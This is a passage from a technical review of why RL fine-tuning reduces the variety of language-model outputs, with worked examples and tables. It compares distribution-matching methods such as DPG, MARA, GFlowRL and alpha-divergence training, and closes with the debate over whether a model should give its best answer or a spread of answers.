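Suppose the entropy is 20 nats among correct answers (H₊) and 60 nats among incorrect ones (H₋). Raising accuracy from 30% to 80% then lowers total entropy from 48.6 to 28.5 nats, even if variety within each group stays the same. This drop is desirable because it comes from giving fewer wrong answers. A loss of useful variety lowers H₊, which one can estimate only after separating out the correct answers. Embedding similarity has the same weakness as total entropy, because a model that stops giving irrelevant answers will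 also look more repetitive.

With a learned reward model, no automatic check separates good answers from bad. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF summaries were both better and more alike, but training could have caused this by removing bad summaries, good ones, or some of both.

### A target that is already narrow

When β is small, tiny differences in reward determine which answers get most of the target's probability. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 good answers, all equally likely under the reference model, with rewards spaced evenly from 0.001 to 1. At β = 1, the best 840 or so together get 90% of the target's probability. That number falls to about 230 at β = 0.1, to 23 at β = 0.01 and to 3 at β = 0.001.

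Even if the reward model's 1,000 scores were exactly right, the target would discard hundreds of answers that were only slightly worse than the best. This may suit a user who wants a single reply, but it leaves little variety for someone who asks again.

A small β does not explain all of the lost variety. Kirk and colleagues' models lost more variety when the penalty was stronger. In the random-number experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, the policy collapsed to one of two numbers that earned the same reward.

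### Raters prefer familiar text

Ties are also less common than they seem if people prefer the more familiar of two equally good answers. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias. They point to psychological research in which people like things more after repeated exposure, and judge text that is easy to process to be more truthful. Their model of the reward adds a term for familiarity:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x) + noise

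The reference model's log-probability is a proxy for familiarity, and α measures the strength of the bias. To estimate α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate correctness and overall helpfulness, with both answers in each pair rated equally correct. The more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07.

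Substituting this reward into the exact solution turns the familiarity term into an extra power of the reference probability:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^{1 + α/β} · exp( r_true(x, y)/β )

The bias increases the ratio between a common joke and an equally good but rarer one, which would otherwise stay as it was in the reference model. If the reference model tells one joke three times as often as the other, an exponent of 2 raises the ratio to 9 to 1, and an exponent of 5 raises it to 243 to 1.

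The size of the exponent in a real system is uncertain. At β = 0.1, putting α = 0.57 directly into the formula gives 6.7. But Zhang and colleagues estimated α from log-probabilities per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If raters respond to the average log-probability per token, the exponent for answers of T tokens is 1 + α/(βT), or only 1.03 for 200 tokens. The bias would then cause severe collapse only at a much smaller β. The estimate of α also depends on the rating scale. Part of the measured preference may reflect real quality, because answers matched on correctness can still differ in clarity or style.

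A reward model that is perfect in Zhang and colleagues' sense, meaning that it predicts human preferences exactly, would reproduce the bias. More comparisons from the same kind of rater would not remove it either. A reward model that measured only true quality would remove this cause, because α would be 0 and the extra exponent would disappear.

An exponent above 1 could also make a model lose problems like the ones Yang's models lost. If the reference model gives the one correct answer 10% of the time and a single wrong answer the other 90%, squaring the probabilities and rescaling them lowers the success rate to 1.2%. If the 90% is instead spread evenly over ninety wrong answers, the same operation raises the success rate to 53%. Yang derives the general version of this result. A verifiable reward involves no human raters, though, so the sharpening there would have to come from something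 else in training.

Trained models can still produce much of the variety they seem to have lost. Zhang and colleagues asked models for five answers with a probability for each, instead of one answer at a time. This raised the diversity of poems for Tülu 3 after DPO from 10.8% to about 30%. Models asked to name a US state kept giving the same few, such as California and Texas. But when asked for a distribution over states, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities close to the states' frequencies in a large sample of web text. The collapse therefore affects the policy's responses to a particular prompt more than what the model has learned.

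### Targets the model cannot represent

The first two causes change the target distribution. A policy can also lose variety because its network cannot reproduce a varied target. Dymetman studied this for 0/1 rewards. As β shrinks, the target approaches the reference model restricted to correct answers, which Dymetman calls the filtered model.

The usual target approaches the filtered model quickly as β falls. If half of the reference model's answers are correct, the target at β = 0.1 is wrong only about once in 22,000 answers. But the filtered model cannot simply replace the usual target, because any ordinary language model gives wrong answers some probability, which makes its reverse KL divergence to the filtered model infinite. Other divergences that reward coverage of the correct answers avoid this problem.

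The trouble starts if no setting of the network's weights gives the filtered model or anything near it. Training then has to choose among imperfect policies, and a small β changes which one wins. The table shows this for Dymetman's five outputs, of which the first three are correct, by comparing four policies on the KL-penalised objective:

| Policy | Probabilities of the five outputs | Correct | KL from reference (nats) | Objective at β = 0.1 | Objective at β = 0.01 |
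|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0 | 100% | 0.69 | 0.931 | 0.993 |
| Varied, with some errors | 0.186, 0.409, 0.335, 0.028, 0.042 | 93% | 0.44 | 0.886 | 0.926 |
| Mostly the third output | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01 | 98% | 1.22 | 0.858 | 0.968 |
| Always the first output | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100% | 2.30 | 0.770 | 0.977 |

The filtered model scores highest at both values of β. If the network cannot represent it, the best remaining policy at β = 0.1 is the varied one, which keeps the correct outputs in their original proportions but makes errors 7% of the time. At β = 0.01, the order of the other three reverses, and the policy that always gives the first output becomes the best of them, because a small gain in accuracy now outweighs a large loss of variety.

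Dymetman argues that real networks face this choice because a single answer is easy to memorise. The network only has to make each token of that answer likely given the ones before it, but to reproduce the filtered model it needs the right probabilities at every point where correct answers diverge. For some simple checks of correctness, there are proofs that no model that writes one token at a time can match the filtered model.

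A toy experiment shows the effect. The outputs were sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence was correct if its first and last tokens matched. The policy's only input was the previous token, so it had no access to the first token when choosing the last. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, which the policy could produce by repeating the previous token. At β = 0.1, training put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model would have given 49% to the other six correct sequences.

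The policy's limited view explains only part of this collapse. With that view, a policy that is always correct can produce at most three of the nine correct sequences. But it could still mix 000, 111 and 222, which would earn the same reward as 000 alone with a smaller KL penalty. Gradient ascent did not find this better policy, perhaps because common outputs gain probability faster during training. Full variety was not an attractive alternative, since the policy closest to the filtered model by forward KL divergence was correct only 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the reference model.

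Large language models condition on all the earlier tokens, so they do not have this limitation, and Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction. But the checker in the experiment made no mistakes, so this cause would also remain with a perfect reward model.

### Noise from the model's own samples

Even a network that could represent its target exactly has to learn from a limited number of random samples. Huang and colleagues isolated the effect of this randomness by giving every answer the same reward of 1. At each step, the current model writes some answers, training makes those answers slightly more likely, and the updated model writes the next batch.

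Each update leaves the model's parameters unchanged on average, but the model's variety can still fall. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time, and one update moves it to either 60/40 or 40/60 with equal chance. The average probability of each answer is still 50%, but entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats in both cases. The next update starts from the uneven split and may move the model back toward 50/50, but on average entropy falls further.

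According to the theorem, if entropy is concave in the parameters along every possible update, meaning that its graph curves downward, then expected entropy cannot rise, and it falls whenever the updates vary. Entropy is always concave in the probabilities, but not always in the parameters. When a single logit controls the probabilities of two answers, entropy is concave in that logit only while the more likely answer has a probability below about 82%. The theorem therefore predicts a drift away from an even split, but does not guarantee that the drift ends in a single answer.

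Huang and colleagues also ran the procedure with a reward of −1 for every answer, to separate the effect of noise from that of the extra reinforcement that likely answers receive. Likely answers now received more punishment, which tends to even out the probabilities. The average update was still zero, and the theorem still predicted that expected entropy would fall. The experiment showed occasional sharp drops in entropy, as the theory implied.

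The theorem does not cover ordinary reinforcement learning, in which rewards differ and the average update is not zero. The evidence for that case is indirect. Subtracting a baseline from the reward, as GRPO and similar algorithms do, makes the updates less noisy. In the researchers' experiments, it consistently reduced the loss of entropy while the final training reward stayed similar.

A perfect reward model would not remove this cause, since the theorem holds when every answer gets the same reward. Larger batches would weaken it, because the variance of the averaged update is inversely proportional to the number of independent samples. Huang and colleagues propose a different remedy, a KL penalty that applies only to changes among the correct answers.

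## Training a model toward a stated distribution

Some causes of lost variety change the target distribution, while others keep training from reaching it. In distribution matching, an alternative to maximising reward, the developer first specifies the distribution the model should have, then separately chooses a divergence and an algorithm to bring the policy close to it. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) compares this approach with RLHF, where the reward, the reference model and β determine the target.

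### Demands on the whole distribution

A reward scores one output at a time, which makes some goals hard to express. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a model that should mention women in half of its texts. Suppose a model writes biographies, and half of them should be about women. No fixed reward makes 50% the single best share. If biographies of women earn a higher reward than the others, expected reward is highest when all the biographies are about women. If they earn a lower reward, it is highest when none are. If all biographies earn the same reward, every share is equally good.

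Distribution matching can encode this requirement directly. The target is the distribution closest to the reference model in KL divergence among those in which half the biographies are about women. It makes every biography of a woman 0.5/0.1 = 5 times as likely as under the reference model, and every other biography 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 times as likely. Within each group, the biographies keep their relative probabilities. The target's KL divergence from the reference model is 0.51 nats.

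A reward with a KL penalty can produce the same distribution indirectly. A bonus of β log 9 for each biography of a woman multiplies the odds by nine, from 1:9 to 1:1. But the developer has to know the starting share to choose the bonus, and the same bonus would give the wrong share on a prompt where the model started at 30%.

In general, one defines a target distribution by giving every output y a non-negative score P(y). The target is then p(y) = P(y)/Z, where Z is the sum of all the scores.

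### The distributional policy gradient

The distributional policy gradient (DPG), which Khalifa and colleagues used to control GPT-2, reduces the forward divergence KL(p ‖ π). Only π changes during training, so the direction that reduces the divergence fastest is

Σ_y p(y) ∇ log π(y)

This is the update for imitating examples drawn from p. Nobody can usually draw such examples directly, so the algorithm samples from the policy and corrects for the difference with importance weights:

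Σ_y p(y) ∇ log π(y) = E_{y∼π} [ (p(y)/π(y)) · ∇ log π(y) ]

The formula resembles REINFORCE with p(y)/π(y) in place of the reward, but this weight falls as the policy produces an output more often. In the biography example, the first samples have a weight of 5 if they are about women and 0.56 otherwise. Once the policy reaches the target, every sample has a weight of 1.

A weight of 1 still pushes up every sampled output. These pushes cancel on average but not within any one batch, so they add noise. Korbak and colleagues reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline from each weight. The baseline is Z, the average of P(y)/π(y) over the policy's samples. If Z is 1, the weights in the example become +4 and −0.44 at the start and zero at the target. Z does not depend on the policy, so one can estimate it from all the samples in a training run. In tests with constraints on topic, sentiment and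 gender, the baseline made training more stable and sample-efficient, and the models satisfied the constraints better.

The baseline does not solve the problem of rare outputs. If the target gives an answer 1% of the time but the policy gives it once in a million samples, the answer's weight is 10,000. A batch of 512 samples has about a 0.05% chance of containing it, and a run of 200 such batches has about a 10% chance. The update is correct on average, but most runs will never sample the answer, and the others will make one very large step. Every method that learns from the policy's own samples has some version of this problem.

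### Forward and reverse KL as training losses

DPG reduces the forward divergence to its target, and RLHF with a KL penalty reduces the reverse divergence. To see the difference, suppose the target gives two good answers 49.5% each and a bad answer 1%. The table compares two imperfect policies:

| Policy | First good answer | Second good answer | Bad answer | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
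|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.63 | 1.59 |
| Broad | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.31 |

Reverse KL is lower for the narrow policy. It averages over the policy's own samples, so the narrow policy's rarely sampled second good answer has little effect, while the broad policy's many bad answers add a lot. Forward KL averages over the target's samples, half of which are the second good answer, so it penalises the narrow policy heavily. It penalises the broad policy only mildly for giving the bad answer 30 times too often.

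The direction of the loss matters only when the network cannot match the target or training stops early. Otherwise, GX-Chen and colleagues argue, the result depends on the target's shape. If a target assigns 99% probability to one answer, a forward loss also trains the model to give that answer 99% of the time.

They also show that a forward KL penalty differs from a forward KL loss. Adding the penalty β · KL(π_ref ‖ π) changes the target, but the resulting gradient is not generally that of a forward divergence to any fixed distribution.

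Even ordinary reinforcement learning can reduce a forward divergence, as Huang and colleagues point out. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, the policy is correct with probability ρ, and π⁺ is the policy restricted to its correct answers. Each correct answer is 1/ρ times as likely under π⁺ as under π, so

KL(π⁺ ‖ π) = log(1/ρ)

On a single prompt, raising expected reward therefore moves the policy in the same direction as reducing this forward divergence. But π⁺ changes along with the policy, so it does not stop correct answers from disappearing.

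Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that the divergence, rather than the target, causes the loss of variety. Their argument fits verifiable rewards, where the usual target keeps correct answers in the same proportions as the reference model, so any further narrowing must happen during training. GX-Chen and colleagues' argument fits learned rewards with a small β, where the target itself is narrow and a different divergence could not restore the variety.

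### Evening out the good answers

One group of methods changes the target so that rare good answers become as likely as common ones. GX-Chen and colleagues do this by adjusting the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), takes the usual training loop and adds a few lines:

```
sample a batch of answers from the policy and score them
good = answers whose reward is at least the threshold
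z = the good answer with the highest reference probability
for each answer y in good:
    new_reward(y) = reward(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))
leave the rewards of all other answers unchanged
update the policy with these rewards and the usual KL penalty
```

Less common good answers get a larger bonus. If the reference model gives one correct proof 15 times as often as another, the rarer proof gains 0.1 × log 15 = 0.27 points at β = 0.1. Putting the new reward into the exponential target gives

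π_ref(y) · exp(new_reward(y)/β) = π_ref(z) · exp(reward(z)/β)

The right-hand side is the same for every good answer, so all of them have equal probability in the target.

On the random-number task, where ordinary training had collapsed, many MARA runs produced 1 and 2 almost equally often. A second test used a learned reward model, as RLHF does. GX-Chen and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B on real user conversations and tested it on creative questions, with a different reward model as judge:

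| Model | Training reward | Reward from the second model | Distinct kinds of answer | Difference in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| RLOO (a form of REINFORCE) | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA scored higher than ordinary training on the second reward model, and its training reward was almost as high. The evidence on variety is weaker. The number of distinct kinds of answer has a standard error of about 0.25, so only the version with the forward penalty clearly improved on RLOO. Every trained model's answers varied less in meaning than the original model's, as measured by embeddings.

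Inverse probability scaling, from Sinha and colleagues, removes the advantage that common outcomes have during training. It divides each outcome's reward by the probability of that outcome, which cancels the factor pᵢ in their equation for expected reward. The logits then change at the rate

dzᵢ/dt = rᵢ − pᵢ · Σₖ rₖ

This rate is zero when pᵢ = rᵢ / Σₖ rₖ, so the policy settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. The update has the same form as DPG with P = r, so it reduces the forward divergence to that target.

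The algorithm estimates an outcome's probability as its share of a group of samples, then divides the outcome's reward by that estimate. In a group of 16, the reward for an outcome that appears once is multiplied by 16, and the reward for one that appears eight times is multiplied by 2. A lower limit on the estimate prevents extreme weights. With a limit of 0.2, for example, no reward is multiplied by more than 5.

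Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles that each have many valid solutions. They measured what share of the valid solutions a trained model found:

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| *FlowRL* | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| Inverse probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These are the largest gains in coverage shown by any of the recent methods, but they depend on the settings. On the causal graphs, 15 combinations of group size and lower limit gave results from 17.6% to 43.9%, and the headline figure is the best of them. Groups of four samples did little better than GRPO.

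HypoSpace also suits the method because its solutions are easy to count. If a group contains 16 essays and no two are identical, each has an estimated probability of 1/16, so the scaling multiplies every reward by the same number. Using the method on free text would first require deciding which answers count as the same. In Sinha and colleagues' grid experiment, the policy reached both goals about equally often but still settled on a few of the paths to each.

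Both groups also generated candidate drug molecules, and both report finding more high-scoring ones than REINVENT, a standard method, did. On one of the two tasks, REINVENT found an average of 5,433 molecules scoring above 0.80 in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment and 1 in Sinha and colleagues'. The experimental settings must therefore have differed greatly, which makes the two groups' results hard to compare.

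### Different losses, similar targets

A second line of work borrows from generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which learn to sample objects in proportion to their reward. *FlowRL* (2025) applies the idea to reasoning models. For each sampled answer, it minimises a loss that Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, also use as their starting point:

( log Z(x) + log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − r(x, y)/β )²

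The loss is zero for every answer only if π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), which is the target of RLHF with a KL penalty. The update is also familiar. If the answers come from the current policy and Z is held fixed, the gradient of the squared error gives each answer the weight

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − β · log Z(x),

up to a constant factor. This is the penalised score from RLHF minus a baseline. *FlowRL* therefore differs in principle from reward maximisation without a penalty, but much less from training with one. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, likewise observe that it still minimises reverse KL.

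*FlowRL* trains a small extra network to predict log Z(x) from the prompt. When Liu and colleagues replaced its predictions with random numbers, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 35.6% to 36.2%, so the network evidently contributed nothing useful. It also made training unstable, with gradients above one million in 55 of 421 steps.

Their own method, GFlowRL, estimates log Z from the answers already sampled for each prompt. At the target, r/β − log(π/π_ref) has the same value, log Z, for every answer, so GFlowRL takes the average of this quantity over the group. It also clips unusually large errors and divides each answer's log-ratio by its length. Results for three trained versions of 7-billion-parameter models, including their scores on the LiveCodeBench programming benchmark, were:

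| Method | Average accuracy, mathematics | One try, code | Sixteen tries, code | Diversity score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 32.5% | 32.8% | 52.3% | 1.21 |
| *FlowRL* | 35.6% | 37.4% | 56.3% | 2.64 |
| GFlowRL | 40.9% | 38.6% | 58.1% | 3.93 |

Another language model assigned the diversity scores. On code, GFlowRL beats GRPO by about 6 points with both one try and sixteen, which is an improvement in accuracy but not clear evidence of wider coverage. Much of the gain on mathematics comes from the clipping, since accuracy fell to 37.0% without it. GFlowRL also trained stably on a 235-billion-parameter model, where FlowRL failed, and averaged 83.4%, compared with 82.4% for GRPO.

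Zhu's *FlowRL*, a conference presentation of the earlier method, reports that a 32-billion-parameter model trained with the method averaged 48.4% on mathematics, about 10 points above GRPO and 5 above PPO. A model gave its solutions a diversity score of 2.28, compared with 1.11 to 1.31 for the other methods. On HypoSpace, however, where valid solutions can be counted, *FlowRL* found fewer than GRPO on two of the three tasks, so a model's diversity score and a count of solutions can disagree.

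Dividing by length changes the target. For answers of T tokens, the loss is now zero when π is proportional to π_ref · exp(T · r/β), so the effective β is T times smaller. With GFlowRL's default 1/β of 8, the target for 1,000-token answers multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e⁸⁰⁰⁰, which leaves essentially no wrong answers. A run of a few hundred steps will not get near this target, which may explain why accuracy hardly changed when Liu and colleagues varied 1/β between 1 and 10.

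Li and colleagues aim for forward KL instead, within each group of sampled answers. Their method, Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), gives answer i a target share of the group and compares it with the policy's share:

pᵢ = exp(rᵢ/α) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/α)

qᵢ = exp(φᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(φⱼ)

Here φᵢ is the answer's average log-probability per token, and α controls how strongly the target favours high rewards. The method adds the average of (pᵢ − qᵢ)² to the GRPO loss. Li and colleagues use squared error instead of forward KL because the gradient of forward KL contains the ratio pᵢ/qᵢ, which can become very large.

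DMPO was tested on optimisation problems such as finding short routes, with its solutions scored against near-optimal ones from specialised solvers. It scored 43.9% on text problems and 43.1% on problems with images, compared with 40.1% and 38.4% for GRPO. The reported gains in mathematical reasoning were 2.0%. These figures measure the quality of solutions, so they are only indirect evidence that the policy explored a wider range.

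Using per-token averages also weakens the claim that DMPO matches a distribution over answers. Suppose two equally rewarded answers of 500 tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.2 and −0.3. Their shares q are 52.5% and 47.5%, close to the even split that the target requires. But the policy is e⁵⁰ times as likely to produce the first answer as the second. The loss can therefore be almost zero even though the policy almost never produces one of the two answers.

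### Keeping correct answers in proportion

Kruszewski and colleagues choose the filtered model, the reference model restricted to correct answers, as their target. Since reverse KL to it is infinite, they use α-divergences, a family that runs from forward KL as α approaches 0 to reverse KL as α approaches 1. Before subtracting a baseline, their algorithm gives each sampled answer the weight

min( (p(y)/π(y))^{1−α} − 1, 10 )

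A wrong answer has p(y) = 0 and a weight of −1. A correct answer that the policy gives at the target rate has a weight of 0. If the policy gives a correct answer at a hundredth of the target rate, its weight is 9 at α = 0.5, but only 0.005 at α = 0.999. Near α = 1, the algorithm therefore separates correct answers from wrong ones but barely favours the correct answers that the policy gives too rarely. At low α, it favours them strongly, though the cap of 10 prevents very rare answers from dominating a batch. Without the cap, training is unstable for α of about 0.5 or less.

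Computing p(y) also requires Z, which here is the reference model's success rate on the problem. The algorithm estimates Z from the policy's samples, using importance weights.

Kruszewski and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. They used about 10,000 problems and kept 200 for testing. GRPO without a KL penalty had a much higher pass@1 than the original model, but the original overtook it at around 16 tries. With α = 0.25, the trained model stayed ahead of the original up to 256 tries, where it had the best result of any method, but its pass@1 was lower than GRPO's. With α of at least 0.995, pass@1 matched that of the reinforcement learning methods, usually with somewhat better coverage.

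An ordinary KL penalty of β = 0.1 also protected coverage. With either that penalty or α = 0.25, only three problems became unsolvable within 256 tries. The α = 0.25 version still did better overall, which supports Kruszewski and colleagues' case against reverse KL. They do not know whether a low α leads to a better final policy or only improves the path training takes. One test they suggest is to start with a low α and raise it gradually.

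The conditional KL penalty, from Huang and colleagues, keeps the ordinary training reward but penalises only changes among correct answers:

maximise ρ − β · KL(π⁺ ‖ π_ref⁺)

Both π⁺ and π_ref⁺ contain only correct answers, so the conditional divergence does not penalise the policy for becoming more accurate. The filtered model gets every answer right and has a conditional divergence of zero, which makes it the exact optimum for any β above zero. The ordinary KL penalty for moving from a 1% success rate to the filtered model is 4.6β.

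The algorithm estimates the penalty by computing log(π/π_ref) for each correct answer in a group and subtracting the average over those answers. Suppose three correct answers have log-ratios of 3, 2 and 1. The penalties are then proportional to 1, 0 and −1, so the answer whose probability has risen most loses reward and the one whose probability has risen least gains some. If all three probabilities had risen by the same factor, no answer would be penalised, whereas an ordinary penalty would reduce the reward for all three.

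In experiments with Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems, a conditional penalty of strength 1 preserved about as much entropy among correct answers as an ordinary penalty of 0.3, and reached higher accuracy. Training with no penalty gave the best accuracy on problems like those in the training set, but performance collapsed on a much harder competition set. The conditional penalty did better than an ordinary penalty of similar strength on both kinds of problem. The published settings list only one random seed, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

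The estimate also needs at least two correct answers in a group. The experiment used groups of four, so if the model solves a problem 1% of the time, only about 6 in 10,000 groups would contain enough correct answers. The penalty is therefore almost always inactive on the hardest problems, where losing a rare solution reduces coverage the most.

The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Target | Divergence or loss | Effect on a rare good output |
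|---|---|---|---|
| DPG | Any distribution given by a score for each output | Forward KL | Large boost when sampled, with a noisy update |
| MARA | Equal probability for all answers above a reward threshold | Usually reverse KL | Becomes as likely as common good answers |
| Inverse probability scaling | Probability proportional to reward | Forward KL | Becomes as likely as other outcomes with the same reward |
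| *FlowRL* and GFlowRL | Reference model times an exponential of the reward | Squared error, equivalent to reverse KL on the policy's own samples | Keeps its ratio to equally good answers |
| DMPO | Exponential of the reward within each sampled group | GRPO loss plus squared error | Gains probability per token if it appears in the group |
| α-divergences | Reference model restricted to correct answers | Between forward and reverse KL | Keeps its ratio to other correct answers, with more weight at low α if it is missing |
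| Conditional KL | Reference model restricted to correct answers | Expected reward with reverse KL among correct answers | Keeps its ratio to other correct answers, if the group contains at least two |

The entries describe the exact targets, or for DMPO the training signal.

### When the reward is wrong

Most of these tests used verifiable rewards, which reliably separate good answers from bad ones. Among the recent methods, only MARA has a reported test on chat with a learned reward model. Such a model provides no clear threshold between good and bad answers, so the developer has to choose one. GX-Chen and colleagues set the threshold at an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch.

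A learned reward also has an arbitrary zero point, which matters for inverse probability scaling. In the four-answer example, the correct scores are 0, 1, 2 and −3. The method requires non-negative rewards, so we might add 3 to each score. The target then gives A 25%, B 33%, C 42% and the harmful answer D 0%. Adding 50 instead would be equally valid under the Bradley–Terry model, but the target would then give D 23.5%.

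The reward model's mistakes also affect every target. Suppose D again has a mistaken score of 8, and the threshold for a good answer is 1. The usual target at β = 1 gives D 12% of the probability. MARA's target gives it 27%, because D counts as one of three equally good answers. Under inverse probability scaling, with no constant added to the scores, D gets 8/11, or 73%. Filtering raises D only from 0.01% to 0.025%, because B, C and D together make up 40% of the reference model's answers and each becomes 2.5 times as likely.

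The difference grows if the reward model misjudges many outputs. Suppose D stands for a thousand harmful texts that together have the same 0.01% of the reference model's probability. MARA's target would give each of them as much probability as B or C, and more than 99% in total. The filtered model would still give them only 0.025% in total. A target that makes rare good answers as likely as common ones does the same for rare bad answers that the reward model scores highly. The filtered model is safer because it relies on the reference model's probabilities, but this also keeps unusual good answers rare.

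A forward loss adds a different risk, because it can leave some probability on bad outputs in order to cover the good ones. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that their method follows the checker's feedback less strictly than reinforcement learning does, and that this would be more worrying if the goal were to control a model's behaviour. Sinha and colleagues warn that preserving variety can preserve undesirable outputs if the reward does not penalise them enough. The risk matters less in theorem proving, where the checker discards failed attempts before anyone relies on them, than in a chat assistant, which usually sends its first answer straight to the user.

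## Whether a model should give its best answer or a spread of answers

Researchers disagree about whether variety in a model's answers is worth preserving. Korbak and colleagues argue that collapse onto a single output would be a fault even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Critics reply that a model should give the best answer it can, and that developers who want varied answers should reward variety.

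### RLHF as Bayesian updating

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between using a probability distribution as a generative model, which should capture a varied range of outputs, and using it as a policy in the strict reinforcement learning sense, which should choose the best action. They regard a language model as a generative model, so they want training to preserve the fluency and variety of its distribution. The expected-reward objective has no separate term for either property.

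In their view, the KL penalty corrects this by turning training into approximate Bayesian inference. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and then rescales. Here the hypotheses are the possible outputs, the reference model supplies the prior, and exp(r/β) serves as the likelihood. The resulting posterior is the target distribution of the KL-penalised objective. Training approaches it by reducing a reverse KL divergence, a standard technique called variational inference.

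The algebra is not in dispute, but the interpretation depends on treating exp(r/β) as the likelihood that an output is optimal, and then assuming that it is optimal, which nobody has observed. A likelihood of this kind cannot exceed 1, so no reward may exceed 0. If rewards have a maximum, subtracting it from every reward solves that problem. In the four-answer example, subtracting 2 from the correct scores gives A, B, C and D likelihoods of 0.14, 0.37, 1 and 0.007 at β = 1, and leaves the target unchanged.

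The Bayesian reading is literally true for some rewards. If r is the logarithm of the probability that a reader finds a text inoffensive, and β = 1, then the target is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the reader finding the text inoffensive.

A preference score can be read more loosely, as evidence about which output is better. Under the Bradley–Terry model, exp(r(y₁) − r(y₂)) is the odds that a person prefers y₁ to y₂, and at β = 1 the update multiplies the ratio of the two outputs' probabilities by those odds. At β = 0.1, it multiplies the ratio by the tenth power of the odds, as if ten independent pieces of evidence had favoured the same output. If 73% of people prefer one answer to another, its probability relative to the other then rises by a factor of about 22,000. The Bayesian argument therefore supports having a KL penalty, but not the small values of β that developers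 often use. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view gives limited guidance on such settings.

They also cite experiments in which reinforcement learning without a KL penalty produced degenerate text, while methods such as DPG, which reduce a divergence but are not equivalent to reinforcement learning, worked well. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it reduces a divergence, not because it maximises reward.

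Later practice weakens the first half of this argument. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* shows a GRPO run on the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 with no KL penalty (β = 0). Over about a million episodes, the verifiable reward climbed while the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated, which the lecture describes as healthy. Training can evidently raise a reliable reward without the penalty, but a rising reward does not show that the model's outputs stayed varied.

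A commenter on the blog version of the paper made a related point about PPO, which already limits how far each update moves the policy. Korbak, in *Aligning language models at Anthropic*, replied that such limits, like early stopping, act as implicit KL penalties, so training still amounts to updating a prior. This is only loosely true, because the policy that early stopping produces depends on the path training took and need not match the exact target for any β.

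### A question with one right answer

Another commenter on the blog post argued that the best action is usually not random, so a model should normally give the output that looks best. This is correct for a factual question asked once. Suppose a model gives one date for a battle 80% of the time and another date 20% of the time, and each date is right with the same probability that the model gives it. A random draw is right 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, while always giving the first date is right 80% of the time.

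Korbak and colleagues concede that there is a case for wanting only the best output in tasks such as translation and summarisation. They still see two benefits in a full distribution: it shows how uncertain the model is, and it avoids reliance on the single most probable text, which is often poor. For example, a model may reach the right answer to a mathematics problem through thousands of different workings, each less probable than one particular wrong solution. The self-consistency method avoids choosing that wrong solution by drawing many solutions and taking the most common final answer.

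Both benefits are reasons to keep a spread of answers inside the system, but not to send the user one picked at random. Researchers can test whether reward maximisation damages that spread by comparing how often a model gives an answer with how often that answer is right, before and after training.

### Ten story ideas

The case for randomness seems stronger when a user asks for ideas. The commenter doubted even this, because staying close to web text seems an odd way to get ten varied samples. Training could instead reward the whole set of ideas and lower the reward when any two are similar.

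If a user asks for ten ideas in one message, the list is a single output, so a deterministic policy that always returns the same ten different ideas can satisfy the request. Variety is harder to achieve when ten people each ask for one idea and the model can't see the other conversations. With 100 equally good ideas to choose from, a policy that picks uniformly at random gives the ten people 9.6 different ideas on average, while a collapsed policy gives them all the same one. Here the ten answers are valued as a set, so a random policy can beat every deterministic one.

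Memory reduces the need for randomness. Suppose exactly one of two approaches solves a problem, and the first has a 60% chance of being the right one. Two attempts succeed with these probabilities:

| How the model chooses its two attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| Always the first approach | 60% |
| Independent draws, 60% first approach and 40% second | 76% |
| First approach, then the second if the first fails | 100% |

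A deterministic policy that takes account of the failed attempt does better than the independent draws in the table, even though those draws use the best possible proportions. The commenter argued more generally that if the reward is for solving the problem after earlier attempts have failed, repeating an answer loses its value, so the policy has a reason to try a different one.

In *All of RobertKirk's Comments + Replies*, RobertKirk also took up the dispute with Korbak. Kirk distinguished collapse onto a bad output, which is clearly harmful and can stall learning, from collapse onto the best output. On this view, anyone who values diversity for its own sake should include it in the objective.

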